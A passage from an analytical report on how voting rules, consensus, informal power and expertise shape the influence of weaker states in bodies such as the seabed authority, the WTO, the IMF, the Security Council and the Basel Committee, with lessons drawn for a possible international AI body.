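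| Subject | 1982 convention | 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The Enterprise's first mine | Member states had to finance it | No state has to pay, and the Enterprise starts through joint ventures |
| Mining technology | Miners had to make it available to the Enterprise | Buyers seek it on commercial terms |
| Production | Limits protected countries that mine on land | No limits, but a fund may assist developing countries whose exports suffer |
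| Later changes to the mining system | Three quarters of members could eventually impose them on all | This power no longer applies |
| Budget | No reserved seats for the largest payers | The five largest payers sit on a Finance Committee while members' dues fund the authority |

The agreement also divided the authority's 36-member Council into four chambers for voting. If consensus fails, most decisions on important matters need two thirds of those voting, and a majority in any one chamber can block them. The table shows the case in which every member votes.

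| Chamber | Members | Votes needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| Large consumers or importers of the minerals | 4 | 3 |
| Largest investors in seabed mining | 4 | 3 |
| Major exporters from mines on land | 4 | 3 |
| Developing states in special-interest and regional seats | Up to 22 | 12 |

Even without the chambers, 13 opponents can block a decision, because the other 23 members fall short of two thirds. The chambers lower the number needed to block from 13 to 12 for the large developing group, and from 13 to three for each of the three small chambers. Separate majorities here therefore mainly protect industrial states from being outvoted. UNCLOS Debate, a website on American membership of the convention, traces the idea to a 1970 proposal by the Nixon administration.

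Mining companies have even stronger protection once the authority's Legal and Technical Commission, an expert body, recommends an application. The Council must then approve it unless two thirds of those voting, including a majority in every chamber, vote to reject it. Two of the four investor states could therefore save an application that the other 34 members wanted to refuse. If the Council does nothing, the application normally takes effect after 60 days. This default matters as much as the size of the majority, because it lets any chamber save an application without giving it an easy way to stop one.

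The 1994 changes also weakened the Assembly, where every member has one vote. The Assembly can act on budgets and on any matter within the Council's competence only on the Council's recommendation, and if it disagrees, it must send the matter back. Wolfrum (1995), a legal scholar, found that the agreement significantly strengthened this arrangement, in which one organ proposes and another decides. Developing countries kept their majority in the Assembly but lost much of the power it had given them.

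### The absence of the United States

Most industrial states, including Germany, Japan, France and Britain, joined after the new terms were agreed, so the concessions achieved a good deal. But developing countries had given up money and technology partly to persuade the United States to join, and the US Senate has never approved the convention.

The agreement still guarantees the United States a seat in the consumer chamber if it joins. In July 2026, members elected Italy to one of that chamber's seats on the understanding that it would give up the seat to the United States, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). American critics point out in UNCLOS Debate's *1994 Agreement does not give U.S. a true veto* that a guaranteed seat is not a veto. To block a decision in the chamber, the United States would need the support of two of the other three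 consumer states. Russia holds one of those seats, and China and Japan have usually held the other two, so the United States would need China or Russia to vote with it. Allies in the investor chamber, such as France, Germany and South Korea, might also block the decision there.

The critics are therefore right about the general voting rule, but they overstate the danger. The Council must adopt mining regulations by consensus, so the United States could block them by itself as a Council member. Many senators also object to royalties and to any international control over American companies, and a better voting rule would not remove those objections.

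The United States is preparing to license seabed mining on its own, under a 1980 law. An April 2025 executive order aims to make the country a leader in seabed minerals "both within and beyond national jurisdiction", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unleashes America’s Offshore Critical Minerals and Resources* (2025). In January 2026 NOAA, the federal ocean agency, created a combined application for exploration and commercial mining. By September it had certified an exploration application from The Metals Company USA, the first certification since Trump took office, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). The Center and another conservation group are suing over the lack of public information.

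Certification is a step towards a licence and does not itself permit mining. In November the Canadian parent company expected NOAA to decide on both an exploration licence and a commercial permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026).

The Metals Company had first worked through the authority, where Nauru and Tonga sponsor its subsidiaries' exploration contracts. In 2021 Nauru used a clause in the 1994 agreement that lets a state whose company wants to mine give the Council two years to finish its regulations. This gave a country of about 12,000 people real influence over the agenda, though it served a foreign company's plans as well as Nauru's. The Council missed the 2023 deadline, and the company turned to the US government.

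The regulations were still unfinished when the authority met in July 2026. By then 46 countries supported a moratorium or pause on deep-sea mining, while others wanted to begin soon. The regulations need consensus in the Council, which any member can block, so the chambers did not cause this delay. Nearly all members agreed that mining outside the convention would be unlawful, but they could not agree to ask an international tribunal for an opinion on it. Only 85 member states, about half, attended the Assembly, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

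### Influence, deadlock and exit

Developing countries did best in the ozone talks because both sides stood to lose if the talks failed. Rich countries could not protect the ozone layer while China and India built new factories for ozone-depleting chemicals. China and India wanted money for substitutes, and the protocol restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. Developing countries could bargain with their veto because both sides needed the decisions it could block.

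Deadlock becomes more likely when one group is content with the status quo. In the seabed talks, governments that oppose mining can accept years without regulations, but those that want mining cannot and have reason to look for another way to get it. The United States could leave the Green Climate Fund even more easily, because it was a donor and saved money by leaving. Developing members kept their veto, but it now applied to a smaller fund.

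The United States would find it similarly easy to leave an AI body in which other states could collectively veto the release of American models, since American companies can build and sell models without that body's approval. A group veto would give its holders more influence if it covered things that frontier states cannot do alone, such as getting other countries to report incidents or recognise the same tests. Frontier states would then have to offer the other group something in return for its votes.

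### The largest members of a bloc

A common objection to bloc vetoes is that they serve the largest countries in the bloc. The ozone treaty's promise of extra money named China and India but not the dozens of smaller countries that also needed help. In 1999 the Multilateral Fund's committee approved $150 million for China and $82 million for India to close their factories for one class of chemicals. When the parties agreed in 2016 to limit hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, India and nine other countries obtained a freeze date of 2028, while all other developing countries got 2024.

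The smaller countries did receive national ozone offices and training, and India's later deadline did not apply to them. They probably gained from belonging to a group whose largest members could credibly refuse to take part. Other countries received larger payments partly because the factories were there.

In the Green Climate Fund, the disagreement within the bloc was more open. *Developing world split on climate finance at UN flagship fund* (2019) reports that the representative of Seychelles argued for efficient decisions because small islands could not wait. Saudi Arabia's representative warned developing countries that voting would put them "in an inferior position". Saudi Arabia could block a decision alone under consensus, but would need three partners under voting. A group veto thus took power from large individual members as well as from donors, which counts against the objection.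 China, which could also have blocked decisions alone, asked for a lower voting threshold.

The poorest countries still have difficulty using the veto. Shortly before the Board adopted the rule of four blocking votes, Liberia's member pointed out that the least developed countries shared only one seat. To block a decision, they would need three partners from other parts of the developing world. A veto over donors also doesn't affect how developing countries divide the money among themselves. GCF Watch's *Day 3 of the 40th GCF Board Meeting* records that, at a later meeting, Gambia's member complained that a project in Angola, with 37 million people, would receive $9 million while one in Azerbaijan, with 10 million, would receive $25 million. That is about ten times as much per person, though two projects are weak evidence about the whole portfolio.

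Germany's member appealed to such differences in July 2026, when she told the poorest and island states that rejecting new sources of money would make them poorer. Pakistan's member accused her of "divide and rule". The least developed countries had been more flexible than Saudi Arabia at the start of the meeting, since their representative could accept a wider range of contributions with safeguards. But the African Group and the island states had strong objections of their own, so Saudi Arabia had not simply imposed its view.

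China's classification as a developing country under both the ozone and climate treaties would cause a larger problem in an AI body. If the body used the same division, each chamber would include one frontier state, and China could help direct the veto meant to protect other states from it. Non-frontier states would have a veto of their own only if the body put the United States and China in one chamber and everyone else in the other.

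The wording of the rule would then determine whether the United States or China could block a decision alone, since a majority of a two-member chamber is both members. Under the Multilateral Fund's rule, which requires a majority in favour in each group, either state could block any decision. Under the seabed rule, a decision is blocked only if a majority of a chamber opposes it, so the two states would have to act together. In the chamber of 191 other states, blocking a decision would take 96 votes if all of them voted.

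## Consensus, agenda-setting and payments outside the vote

Several bodies with elaborate voting rules hardly ever vote, including the ozone fund, the IMF and the World Bank. Governments settle most of their differences while the text is being drafted, or through aid, loans and access to markets. Non-frontier states could therefore win good voting rights in an AI body and still have little influence on its decisions.

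### Consensus in trade negotiations

The World Trade Organization (WTO) sets trade rules for its members, which include all the largest economies. It replaced the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) in 1995. The GATT's 1947 text provided for votes and did not mention consensus, according to *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005). Members came to decide by consensus in practice, and the WTO's founding agreement made this the normal method, with voting as a fallback that members almost never use. Formally, the smallest member therefore has the same veto as the United States.

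*In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002), by the legal scholar Richard Steinberg, tries to explain why powerful states have kept this rule and why the results still favour them. It distinguishes two kinds of bargaining. In law-based bargaining, states respect the formal rules, and each accepts only an agreement that leaves it no worse off. In power-based bargaining, states use advantages from outside the rules, such as the size of their markets, to make refusal damaging for others. Every member still consents, but some may end up worse off than if there had been no negotiation.

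Steinberg finds that trade rounds, which are long negotiations covering many subjects, have begun with law-based bargaining and ended with power-based bargaining. This order favours the powerful, because a launch produces only an agenda and the binding rules come at the end. The United States and the European Community, the EU's forerunner, dominated the drafting in between. They typically worked out a position together, tested it with a few other large traders, and then took it to "Green Room" meetings of perhaps two or three dozen delegations. When the full membership saw a draft, a delegation that disliked one clause had to decide whether opposing it was worth risking the whole package.

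At the end of the Uruguay Round, which created the WTO, the United States and the European Community combined tariff cuts with new obligations on patents, services and investment, many of which developing countries had opposed. Members had to accept or reject the whole package. The United States and the Community also withdrew from the old GATT, so countries that refused the package would lose their guaranteed access to the world's two largest markets.

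In *The Ringmaster of Doha*, Wade describes an uneven result. A developing country that fails to enforce 20-year patents can face a WTO complaint and then trade penalties. Developed countries agreed in principle to transfer technology but are unlikely to face penalties if they do not.

In Steinberg's view, consensus is a form of "organized hypocrisy" that benefits powerful states. Weaker states' objections reveal what they could accept, which helps the drafters write a package that will only just pass. The rule also lets all states uphold the principle that they are equal.

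His account fits the Uruguay Round better than the Doha Round that followed. Focus on the Global South's *Power Politics in the WTO* (2003) collects complaints from developing-country delegates that the draft for the 2001 Doha meeting ignored their positions. The publisher campaigns against the WTO, so it had reason to choose the angriest delegates. India still won a requirement at Doha that talks on investment, competition and government procurement could begin only by "explicit consensus" at a later meeting. Members never reached that consensus, and in 2004 they dropped all three subjects, although the EU had wanted them for years.

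A veto is therefore more useful to a weaker state before the final package exists, when the state can still remove one subject without blocking the rest. However, using it can push negotiations into other forums. As large developing countries learned to refuse deals, trade negotiations moved from the WTO to bilateral and regional treaties, where a small country faces a large one alone. Staff of international organisations also tend to see consensus as an obstacle to solving problems, according to a survey that Forethought summarises.

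### The 2026 proposals to change the WTO's rule

In 2026 the WTO's members were arguing over whether to weaken the veto. Much of the dispute concerned plurilateral agreements, which bind only the members that sign them but need everyone's consent to enter the WTO's rulebook. Supporters of an agreement on electronic commerce asked for that consent in February and December 2025 and were refused both times. 66 members concluded it anyway, alongside the 2026 ministerial meeting in Yaoundé, Cameroon, and began using WTO facilities to run it.

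*Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO* (Naidu, 2026) focuses on what each proposal would change in law, not on whether it is wise. Naidu works for the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries. Britain and the EU want to stop single members or small groups from keeping plurilateral agreements out of the WTO. Argentina would make an objector prove in writing that a vital national interest is at stake. The United States would let an agreement operate outside the WTO for a fixed period and bring it in once enough members had joined. Australia suggests a lighter standard of consensus for procedural matters and argues that members may already vote when consensus fails.

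India, the African Group and the group of least developed countries defend the veto as it stands. In reply to Australia, African, Caribbean and Pacific states argue that some 75 years of practice have made consensus the real rule, whatever the text allows. Other delegates rely on the text itself. According to Third World Network, when a facilitator of the reform talks reported that members saw consensus as a "behavioural norm", one envoy replied that for many countries the written rules take precedence. These two defences are hard to reconcile because the written rules provide for voting.

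Developing countries favor consensus at the WTO even though they make up most of its membership and could win many votes. A rich state can assemble a majority by offering something to enough poor ones, and a veto protects each country from the deals that others make. Outvoting the United States might also only persuade it to leave.

The existing rules also protect the veto from its critics, as the legal routes in Naidu's analysis show.

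| Proposed change | What it requires | Who can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the definition of consensus | Amendment that all members accept | Any one member |
| Admit plurilateral agreements without consensus | Amendment that all members accept | Any one member |
| Let each state judge its own use of the security exception | Interpretation by three quarters of members | Just over a quarter of members |
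| Run a plurilateral agreement outside the WTO | Agreement among the participants | Nobody outside the group |

The third row concerns an American proposal on the WTO exception that lets states restrict trade to protect essential security. Under the proposal, a dispute panel would only note that a state had invoked the exception, without reviewing its reasons. A government that cut off AI exports could rely on this interpretation wherever WTO rules applied. Developing countries make up more than enough of the WTO's membership to block the proposal if they stay united.

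The last row shows the limits of a veto. If non-participants object to admitting a plurilateral agreement to the WTO, the United States proposes keeping it outside the organization. India can block an agreement from becoming WTO law, but 66 other members can still follow it, and those who join later may have to accept rules they did not help write.

Even some of the more modest proposals could hurt small delegations. Under a silence procedure, members consent unless they object by a deadline. Naidu warns that a mission with too few staff to follow every subject could consent by accident. Congo wants members to choose the chair of the reform talks by consensus, and wants facilitators to report only what members agree on, not their own impressions. These demands matter because whoever writes the summary often writes the next draft.

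### Formal rules in ordinary times

In Steinberg's account, powerful states dominate a negotiation from beginning to end. *Controlling Institutions* (2011), by the political scientist Randall Stone, proposes a more limited dominance, in which organisations follow their formal rules in ordinary business but leading states take informal control when their interests are urgent.

Stone (2013), in *Informal governance in international organizations*, divides power into three kinds. Formal power consists of votes, vetoes and committee seats. Informal power is the ability to get results outside normal channels, for example by lobbying an organisation's head before a proposal exists. Structural power comes from having a good alternative to the organisation, when taking it would hurt the other members. A state with such an alternative cannot credibly promise to obey a rule that badly damages its interests,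 because everyone knows it could leave.

The other members therefore let the leading state intervene when it cares intensely, and in return they get more formal rights than their strength alone would bring. This bargain holds only if interventions are rare, because weaker members no longer gain from belonging if the leading state interferes too often. But if weaker members make interference too difficult, the leading state may lose interest in the organisation.

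At the IMF, this control works through the preparation of loans. Staff negotiate a loan with the borrowing country, and management brings it to the Executive Board, whose directors cannot amend it. Most directors never see the confidential briefs that set the negotiators' limits. But American officials talk to the staff before and after missions to countries that matter to the United States, and in the largest crises they have taken part in the detailed negotiations. PONARS Eurasia's *Controlling Institutions* summarises a talk in which Stone explained that directors who dislike the result usually abstain, following a "norm of deference" to the United States. He added that Belgium had more influence than China at the time because it participated more, so a small state can gain from informality too.

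### The evidence from IMF loans

Stone (2008), in *The Scope of IMF Conditionality*, tested this theory on the IMF's records of 96 countries that borrowed between 1992 and 2002. Borrowers must usually promise reforms, such as smaller deficits or stricter bank supervision. Stone sorted these conditions into 19 categories and counted how many categories applied to a country at each review, which was about six on average. He used American foreign aid as a sign of how much the United States valued a country.

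He first estimated which countries applied for loans and which the IMF was willing to accept. Recipients of American aid were 39 percent more likely to win approval than other countries, after allowing for differences such as foreign debt and institutional capacity, but this result was only just statistically significant. Aid from other rich countries and voting with the United States at the UN had no clear effect.

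The findings on conditions are stronger. Stone expected American help to matter only when a borrower was vulnerable, because a government would not use up goodwill in Washington on a loan it could do without. Among vulnerable countries with capable governments, a substantial increase in American aid (one standard deviation) was associated with a range of conditions about a third narrower, which for a typical programme would mean four categories instead of six. Countries with weak institutions benefited less. Among the few borrowers that were neither vulnerable nor well governed, more aid was associated with about 20 percent more conditions.

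The United States does not give aid at random, so some other difference between recipients and other countries could explain the recipients' easier terms. Stone replies that such a difference would have to matter only when a country was vulnerable, which is harder to believe. This does not rule out the possibility that the United States values countries whose collapse would spread to others, in which case IMF staff would have their own reasons to be lenient in a crisis.

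Later work also suggests that American influence can tighten IMF conditions as well as soften them for friends of the United States. *Lobbying for Conditionality*, by Park and Stone, finds that lobbying by American financial firms on banking issues is associated with more financial conditions in IMF programmes, and broader lobbying by the same firms with fewer. If the relationship is causal, private companies can use the same informal channel as their government, sometimes to the opposite effect.

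### What this implies for an AI emergency

Suppose an AI body could ask a developer to delay a dangerous model. If Stone is right, the body's formal rules would govern routine matters such as testing methods and incident reports, and non-frontier states' votes would count there. In an emergency, when other states would most want a say, the state hosting the developer would take over. The export controls of June 2026 partly fit this prediction, because the United States acted alone when it judged the danger urgent. But it had no such body's rules to set aside, so the episode doesn't show whether rules would have slowed it down.

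In such an emergency in June, Britain asked for the kind of special treatment that American allies can get at the IMF, but did not get it. When the United States obtains an easier IMF loan for a friend, all the members share the cost, whereas exempting Britain would have required Washington to accept a risk it considered serious. The IMF evidence may therefore overstate what allies could gain by asking for favours on AI.

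Other rich countries defer to the United States at the IMF because they broadly agree with it about how economies should work. Stone contrasts this with the WTO, where members expected lasting conflicts and gave the organisation much less discretion. An AI body that included both the United States and China would probably resemble the WTO, because neither state would want the body's staff to have emergency powers that the other might capture. In a crisis, the two would be more likely to deal with each other directly.

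Non-frontier states could still make informal control harder. Stone argues that powerful states can more easily influence officials with wide discretion than judges who must give legal reasons. An AI body could let a frontier state act first but require it to inform all members within days, explain the danger and justify any extension after a month. Fable would still have gone offline on 12 June, but Britain and the EU would have had a fixed date and a formal occasion to challenge the ban, rather than depending on a dinner in Évian.

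### What a temporary seat brings

A leading state can also influence other members directly by rewarding them. The UN Security Council is a good place to test this because its ten elected members serve two-year terms and cannot serve two in a row.

*How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker 2006) tracked American aid to developing countries from 1946 to 2001. It compared countries on the Council with the same countries in other years and with developing countries that had no seat. On average, a seat raised a country's aid from the United States by 59 percent and its development aid from the UN by 8 percent. The increase in UN aid came mainly through UNICEF, the children's agency, over which the United States has long had great influence.

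Aid might rise for reasons other than vote-buying. A seat might draw attention to a poor country's needs, or a country might win both a seat and more aid because it was becoming more prominent. Kuziemko and Werker tested these explanations by looking at when aid changed. It rose sharply in the year of a country's election, stayed high during its term and fell back almost at once afterwards. Neither growing prominence nor donors' new awareness of poverty would normally end just as a two-year term did. Aid also rose more in years when the Council dealt with major crises, by 166 percent according to Mother Jones' *Foreign Aid Used to Manipulate U.N. Votes*. Countries can't easily predict such crises when they stand for election, so this is good evidence that donors were responding to the value of the vote.

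Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland found a similar pattern in international lending in two papers from 2009. The first covered 157 countries from 1970 to 2004 and found that Council members received more World Bank projects, though not larger loans. The second covered 191 countries from 1951 to 2004 and found that members were more likely to have an IMF programme, with some evidence that their programmes carried fewer conditions. Both papers allowed for lasting differences between countries, so they did not simply compare large, well-connected states with the rest.

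Statistical studies of this kind can produce false positives, because aid to the same country tends to stay high or low for years. *Foreign aid funnel?* tested for this by repeatedly shuffling the dates of countries' Council terms, within the limits of the election rules, and measuring the apparent effect each time. If shuffled terms had often produced effects as large as the real ones, the earlier results could have been due to chance. The reanalysis largely confirmed the earlier results.

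Seats on the World Bank's own board also seem to bring countries more money. Kaja and Werker (2010) found that developing countries with a director on the board received roughly twice as much from the Bank's main lending arm as they otherwise would have. In research that Stone summarises, Morrison found that favouritism towards board members declined after institutional reforms, which the United States and other donors had promoted through informal influence. Powerful states thus used informal influence to reduce an advantage that smaller states had gained from board seats.

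### Power, or a vote worth buying

Extra money for an elected Security Council member could mean that the seat gives the member power, or only that it makes the member worth buying. By the usual measures, elected members have very little power. Kuziemko and Werker cite a Shapley–Shubik index calculation that assigns 19.6 percent of the power to each permanent member and less than 0.2 percent to each elected member. But a resolution needs nine votes and there are only five permanent members, so its supporters need at least four elected members, and any seven elected members can block it together. The United States may also want more than nine votes, since a near-unanimous resolution makes military action easier to defend at home and abroad.

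The aid figures cannot show whether any government changed its vote. A government may have accepted money to support a resolution it already favoured, in which case it benefited and the donor gained nothing. If it voted against its own judgement, the donor gained the influence that came with its vote. Another government might have used its seat to bargain for changes in the text, which aid statistics would not record.

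Individual cases suggest that donors try to change votes and sometimes fail. Yemen refused to support the use of force against Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War, and the United States cut aid to Yemen. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States reportedly promised elected members of the Security Council large rewards for their support, but still could not get a majority. Those members could deny the United States a resolution but could not prevent the war.

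On the whole, the vote-buying explanation fits the Security Council better, because the payments closely follow the importance of the votes. Access more easily explains the World Bank results. The Bank's board rarely votes, so there are fewer votes to buy, but a country with its own director knows the staff and learns early which projects are likely to succeed. This gives the country influence over its own loans, which is much narrower than influence over the Bank's general policy.

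Money also affects who gets a seat. *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council* (2025) finds that states giving more aid are more likely to win election. If an AI body elected its rotating members, rich middle powers could campaign by offering computing time or training, and the poorest states might serve less often than their numbers would suggest.

Frontier states would have even better ways to reward votes in such a body. A foreign aid budget usually passes through a legislature, but a government attracts much less publicity when it speeds up a chip export licence or encourages a company to open a data centre. If a rotating seat mainly gives a state a vote to sell, these offers would be most generous during an emergency, when that vote mattered most. The state holding the seat might benefit, but the other states in its region, which it was supposed to represent,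 would get nothing and could lose a vote they had counted on.

A secret ballot would make votes harder to buy, because the buyer could not check how a member had voted. It would also prevent citizens and regional allies from holding their representative to account. If seats mainly bring access, the better remedy is to give every member the same documents and contact with staff, whether or not it has a seat. The body could also distribute training and computing time by a published formula, so that no member gained or lost them because of how it voted. But the formula would cover only what the body itself distributes, and no vote there would stop the United States from making a country wait for an export licence, as Kazakhstan had to.

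## Expertise, staffing and coalitions

A government can have a seat and a vote and still contribute little if its delegates cannot attend every meeting or judge the technical arguments. A good test of this is the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes international standards for banks, such as how much capital they must hold against losses. In early 2009, after the financial crisis, it admitted the remaining G20 countries, including China, India, Brazil and Indonesia. The new members had the same formal rights as the United States, but few had comparable expertise.

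### Emerging economies on the Basel Committee

The new members joined the committee as it was negotiating Basel III, a package of stricter banking rules. Walter (2019) writes in *Emerging Countries in Global Financial Standard Setting* that the main disputes were between the United States and Europe. Duvvuri Subbarao, who headed India's central bank from 2008 to 2013, later complained that rich countries settled matters before the formal meetings and that emerging markets "have a vote but not a voice".

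Participation figures support this complaint. Jones and Knaack (2017) report in *The Future of Global Financial Regulation* that regulators from emerging economies were less engaged than their peers. Officials and firms from developing countries never made up more than 20 percent of respondents to public consultations on Basel standards.

Jones and Knaack suggest that these regulators lacked technical capacity and cross-border experience, and that few firms from their countries were active in the international associations that lobby on banking rules. They also blame an agenda built around the problems of advanced economies. Walter reports from interviews that regulators from one emerging economy could not take a full part in some working groups because they had poorer data on their own banks.

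Training and better data would help countries that lack capacity, but not those that find the agenda irrelevant. Subbarao said that emerging economies had not engaged because they did not relate to the issues. Timing may also have mattered, because the committee agreed many of the new standards by September 2010, which gave newcomers less than two years to learn how it worked.

The emerging economies did get results on two issues. Early proposals would have made it more expensive for banks to finance trade, and the committee revised them after emerging members objected. Later it considered making banks hold capital against their own governments' bonds, which many countries treat as risk-free. Members could not agree, and in 2017 the committee left the choice to each country. In both cases some advanced members wanted the same outcome, so the emerging economies may not have been decisive.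 The second result also preserved existing practice, which is easier than changing it in a body that works by consensus.

No new member has left or threatened to leave. Walter concludes that many accept limited influence in return for what their officials learn from more experienced regulators. The standards also leave them plenty of freedom, since the final Basel III text contains 22 clauses on national discretion. Walter's evidence comes partly from off-the-record conversations with officials, who may speak well of an exclusive group they belong to. When he asked whether neighbouring countries should join, they usually preferred to keep the membership as it was.

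China has gained more influence than the others. According to Walter, it first copied international standards, then used them to push domestic reform, and since 2016 has adapted them to its own needs. Other participants see its influence growing, though it does not yet match that of the United States. But China's economy was 38 times the size of South Africa's in 2019, so it is hard to separate the effect of expertise from that of size.

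Countries outside the Basel Committee have the least say, yet they often follow its rules to reassure investors and foreign regulators. By 2015, 70 of them were applying at least part of Basel II, the earlier package. Some of the rules suit them badly. Basel III, for example, ties the capital a bank needs to its borrowers' credit ratings, but most African countries have no local rating agency. Oxford's Global Economic Governance Programme finds that regulators from poorer countries had "little to no influence" on the standards over four decades, despite channels for consulting them. If an AI body let outsiders comment on its testing standards, they could easily have just as little influence.

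### Who attends and who speaks

Researchers have measured participation most closely at the UN's yearly climate summits. At the 2014 summit, observers counted at least 17 official meetings running at once, and the 2019 summit ran more than 40 hours over schedule. Klöck, Baatz and Wendler (2025), in *Procedural justice and (in)equitable participation in climate negotiations*, estimate that a country needs about 15 delegates to cover the relevant meetings, talk to the press and get some rest. From 2015 to 2023 the average delegation had 61 members, but 31 countries averaged fewer than 15, and 105 sent 15 or fewer at least once.

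The threshold is rough. Klöck and colleagues base it on earlier research, including a survey in which most negotiators from small island states thought their country needed between four and ten delegates. Attendance lists also include security staff, campaigners and sometimes oil company employees. Only 16 countries fell below the threshold at the 2023 summit in Dubai, but India's delegation had grown from 35 people to 808 in four years, and most of the newcomers were probably not negotiators.

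Large delegations do not guarantee influence either. Vlcek (2023) studied delegations to the UN General Assembly from 1993 to 2016 and found that China sent significantly fewer people after 2008 than before, although its power was growing. Size seems to matter most for the smallest delegations, which have no say in a meeting when all their delegates are busy in another. Governments can partly compensate by sending experienced negotiators or borrowing delegates from outside government, two of the strategies that Klock and Castro (2022) examine.

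The political scientist Diana Panke counted formal statements in environmental organisations and found that many states join and pay their fees but often do not speak, even when their delegations attend. She attributes this silence mainly to a lack of capabilities. Differences among the states that do speak come from how much they care about the subject. Her count leaves out working groups and coffee breaks, which have no minutes, so it may miss the places where small states are most effective. Some silence is also deliberate, because a government that depends on a powerful partner may prefer not to take a public position.

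### Climate authors and food-standards delegates

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has tried to widen participation among experts. It appointed 664 authors and editors for its seventh assessment, 51 percent of them from developing countries and economies in transition (IPCC, 2025), up from 44 percent for the sixth.

The increase looks smaller if one counts authors by where they work. Tandon (2025), in *IPCC’s seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*, finds that half the authors are citizens of Global South countries but only 42 percent work at institutions there. Britain has 59 authors, while all of Africa has about 70. The United States has 55, although its government ordered federal climate scientists to stop work on the assessment in February 2025. A country with many universities can evidently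 remain well represented when its government withdraws.

The poorest countries have gained least. *Participant Diversity* (2022), a chapter in a book on the IPCC, reports that low-income and lower-middle-income countries supplied only 14 percent of the sixth assessment's authors. It adds that many authors counted as Southern belong to academic networks based in the North. Even after appointment, Southern authors and people who were not native English speakers faced barriers that limited their participation, according to IPCC authors in *Adverse Climate*. For the current assessment, 57 early-career scientists from developing and transition countries are supporting the chapter teams, according to the InterAcademy Partnership's *Global Climate Excellence*, though mostly with technical help and coordination.

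These figures don't show whether Southern authors changed a report's conclusions, but including them probably made governments more willing to accept the reports. One contributor quoted in *Participant Diversity* thought that half a dozen European men could write a good climate report but that it would have a fraction of the impact. The UN's scientific panel on AI has a similar reason to recruit widely, but its 40 members will depend even more on research done in a few countries.

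The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, tried paying for people to attend its meetings. Its standards matter to exporters because the WTO uses them as a benchmark in food safety disputes. When the UN's food and health agencies announced a $40 million trust fund, the journalist Nicky Lewis reported that an evaluation of Codex in the early 2000s had drawn attention to severe budget constraints among its poorer members. Between 2004 and 2015 the fund paid for 2,359 participants to attend meetings, according to FAO, the food agency. More than 120 countries were eligible, so this averaged fewer than two people per country per year.

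Attendance can decide a vote. In 2012 Codex adopted limits for ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs and cattle grow leaner, by 69 votes to 67, so three more opponents in the room would have defeated them. But most of the work happens in technical committees, where a delegate needs data and a national position. A second fund therefore moved from paying for travel to building expertise at home. It supported 43 projects involving 62 countries, and Codex Alimentarius' *Codex Trust Fund* credits it with more proposals and better-prepared positions from poorer members. This is the organisation's own assessment, and it measures participation, not changes in the standards.

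### Small islands and the 1.5°C goal

Weak states sometimes achieve more than their staffing would suggest. *The power of the "weak" and international organizations* (Snidal, Hale and colleagues, 2024) introduces a collection of research on how they do it. In two of the best-known cases, one from climate and one from trade, coalitions borrowed much of their expertise.

By the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit, the Alliance of Small Island States was calling for governments to limit global warming to 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels, while the large economies had settled on 2°C. The islands did not get the lower limit adopted, but they obtained a promise that governments would review the goal by 2015 and consider 1.5°C, which put their proposal on the agenda for the next six years.

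The review brought scientists and negotiators together in meetings from 2013 to 2015. Its final report warned that 2°C was not a safe level of warming and that a lower limit would be preferable. Saudi Arabia resisted drawing firm conclusions from the report, but by then more than 100 countries supported the lower figure. Climate Analytics, a research organisation in Berlin, had supplied the islands with scientific advice, partly with German government money.

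In 2015 Tony de Brum, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, began gathering ministers from rich and poor countries for private meetings. The group first appeared in public as the High Ambition Coalition in the second week of the Paris summit. Its members included the EU and many African, Caribbean and Pacific states. The United States joined within days, and Brazil joined just before the summit ended. The Paris Agreement commits its parties to hold warming "well below" 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C.

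Support from large states was essential, and those states had their own reasons for giving it. The coalition helped the EU and the United States divide the developing countries and put pressure on China and India. The wording also committed large states to little, since the agreement lets each country set its own emissions target. In return, the islands accepted that the clause recognising the damage climate change causes could not be used as a basis for liability or compensation, a condition included in the accompanying decision at American insistence.

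Even so, the 1.5°C figure is hard to explain without the islands. The large economies had endorsed 2°C in 2009, and nobody else had pressed for 1.5°C for as long. The islands therefore influenced the agenda and the text, but their effect on what countries did is less certain. The Paris summit asked the IPCC for a report on 1.5°C, and the report's finding that carbon dioxide emissions would have to reach net zero around 2050 shaped many national targets. But 2024 was the first calendar year to exceed 1.5°C, and the United States left the Paris Agreement for a second time in January 2026.

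### The Doha Declaration on medicines and patents

The WTO's patent rules cover medicines, but they let governments issue compulsory licences, which allow another firm to make a patented product without the owner's consent. In the late 1990s, poor countries with severe HIV epidemics were afraid to use these licences. About 40 drug companies had sued South Africa over a law designed to lower medicine prices, and the United States had threatened the country with trade measures.

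Groups such as Médecins Sans Frontières and South Africa's Treatment Action Campaign made these actions embarrassing by drawing attention to the price of HIV treatment, which cost more than $10,000 a year in rich countries. In February 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered it for $350 a year. The companies dropped their lawsuit in April, and in June the United States withdrew a WTO complaint against Brazil's patent law.

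African governments took the opportunity to ask the WTO's intellectual property council for a special session on medicines, which it held that June. In September, about 60 developing countries proposed a declaration that nothing in the WTO's intellectual property agreement "shall prevent" members from protecting public health. The United States, Switzerland and others proposed a weaker text. The United States also offered concessions only to the poorest countries and African countries, which might have split the developing countries, but they stayed united.

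In October 2001, letters containing anthrax killed several people in the United States. The American government threatened to override Bayer's patent on an antibiotic if the company did not lower its price. That threat made it harder to deny poor countries the same option. A month later in Doha, ministers declared that the TRIPS agreement "does not and should not prevent" measures to protect public health. They confirmed that each country can choose its grounds for a compulsory licence and decide what counts as a national emergency.

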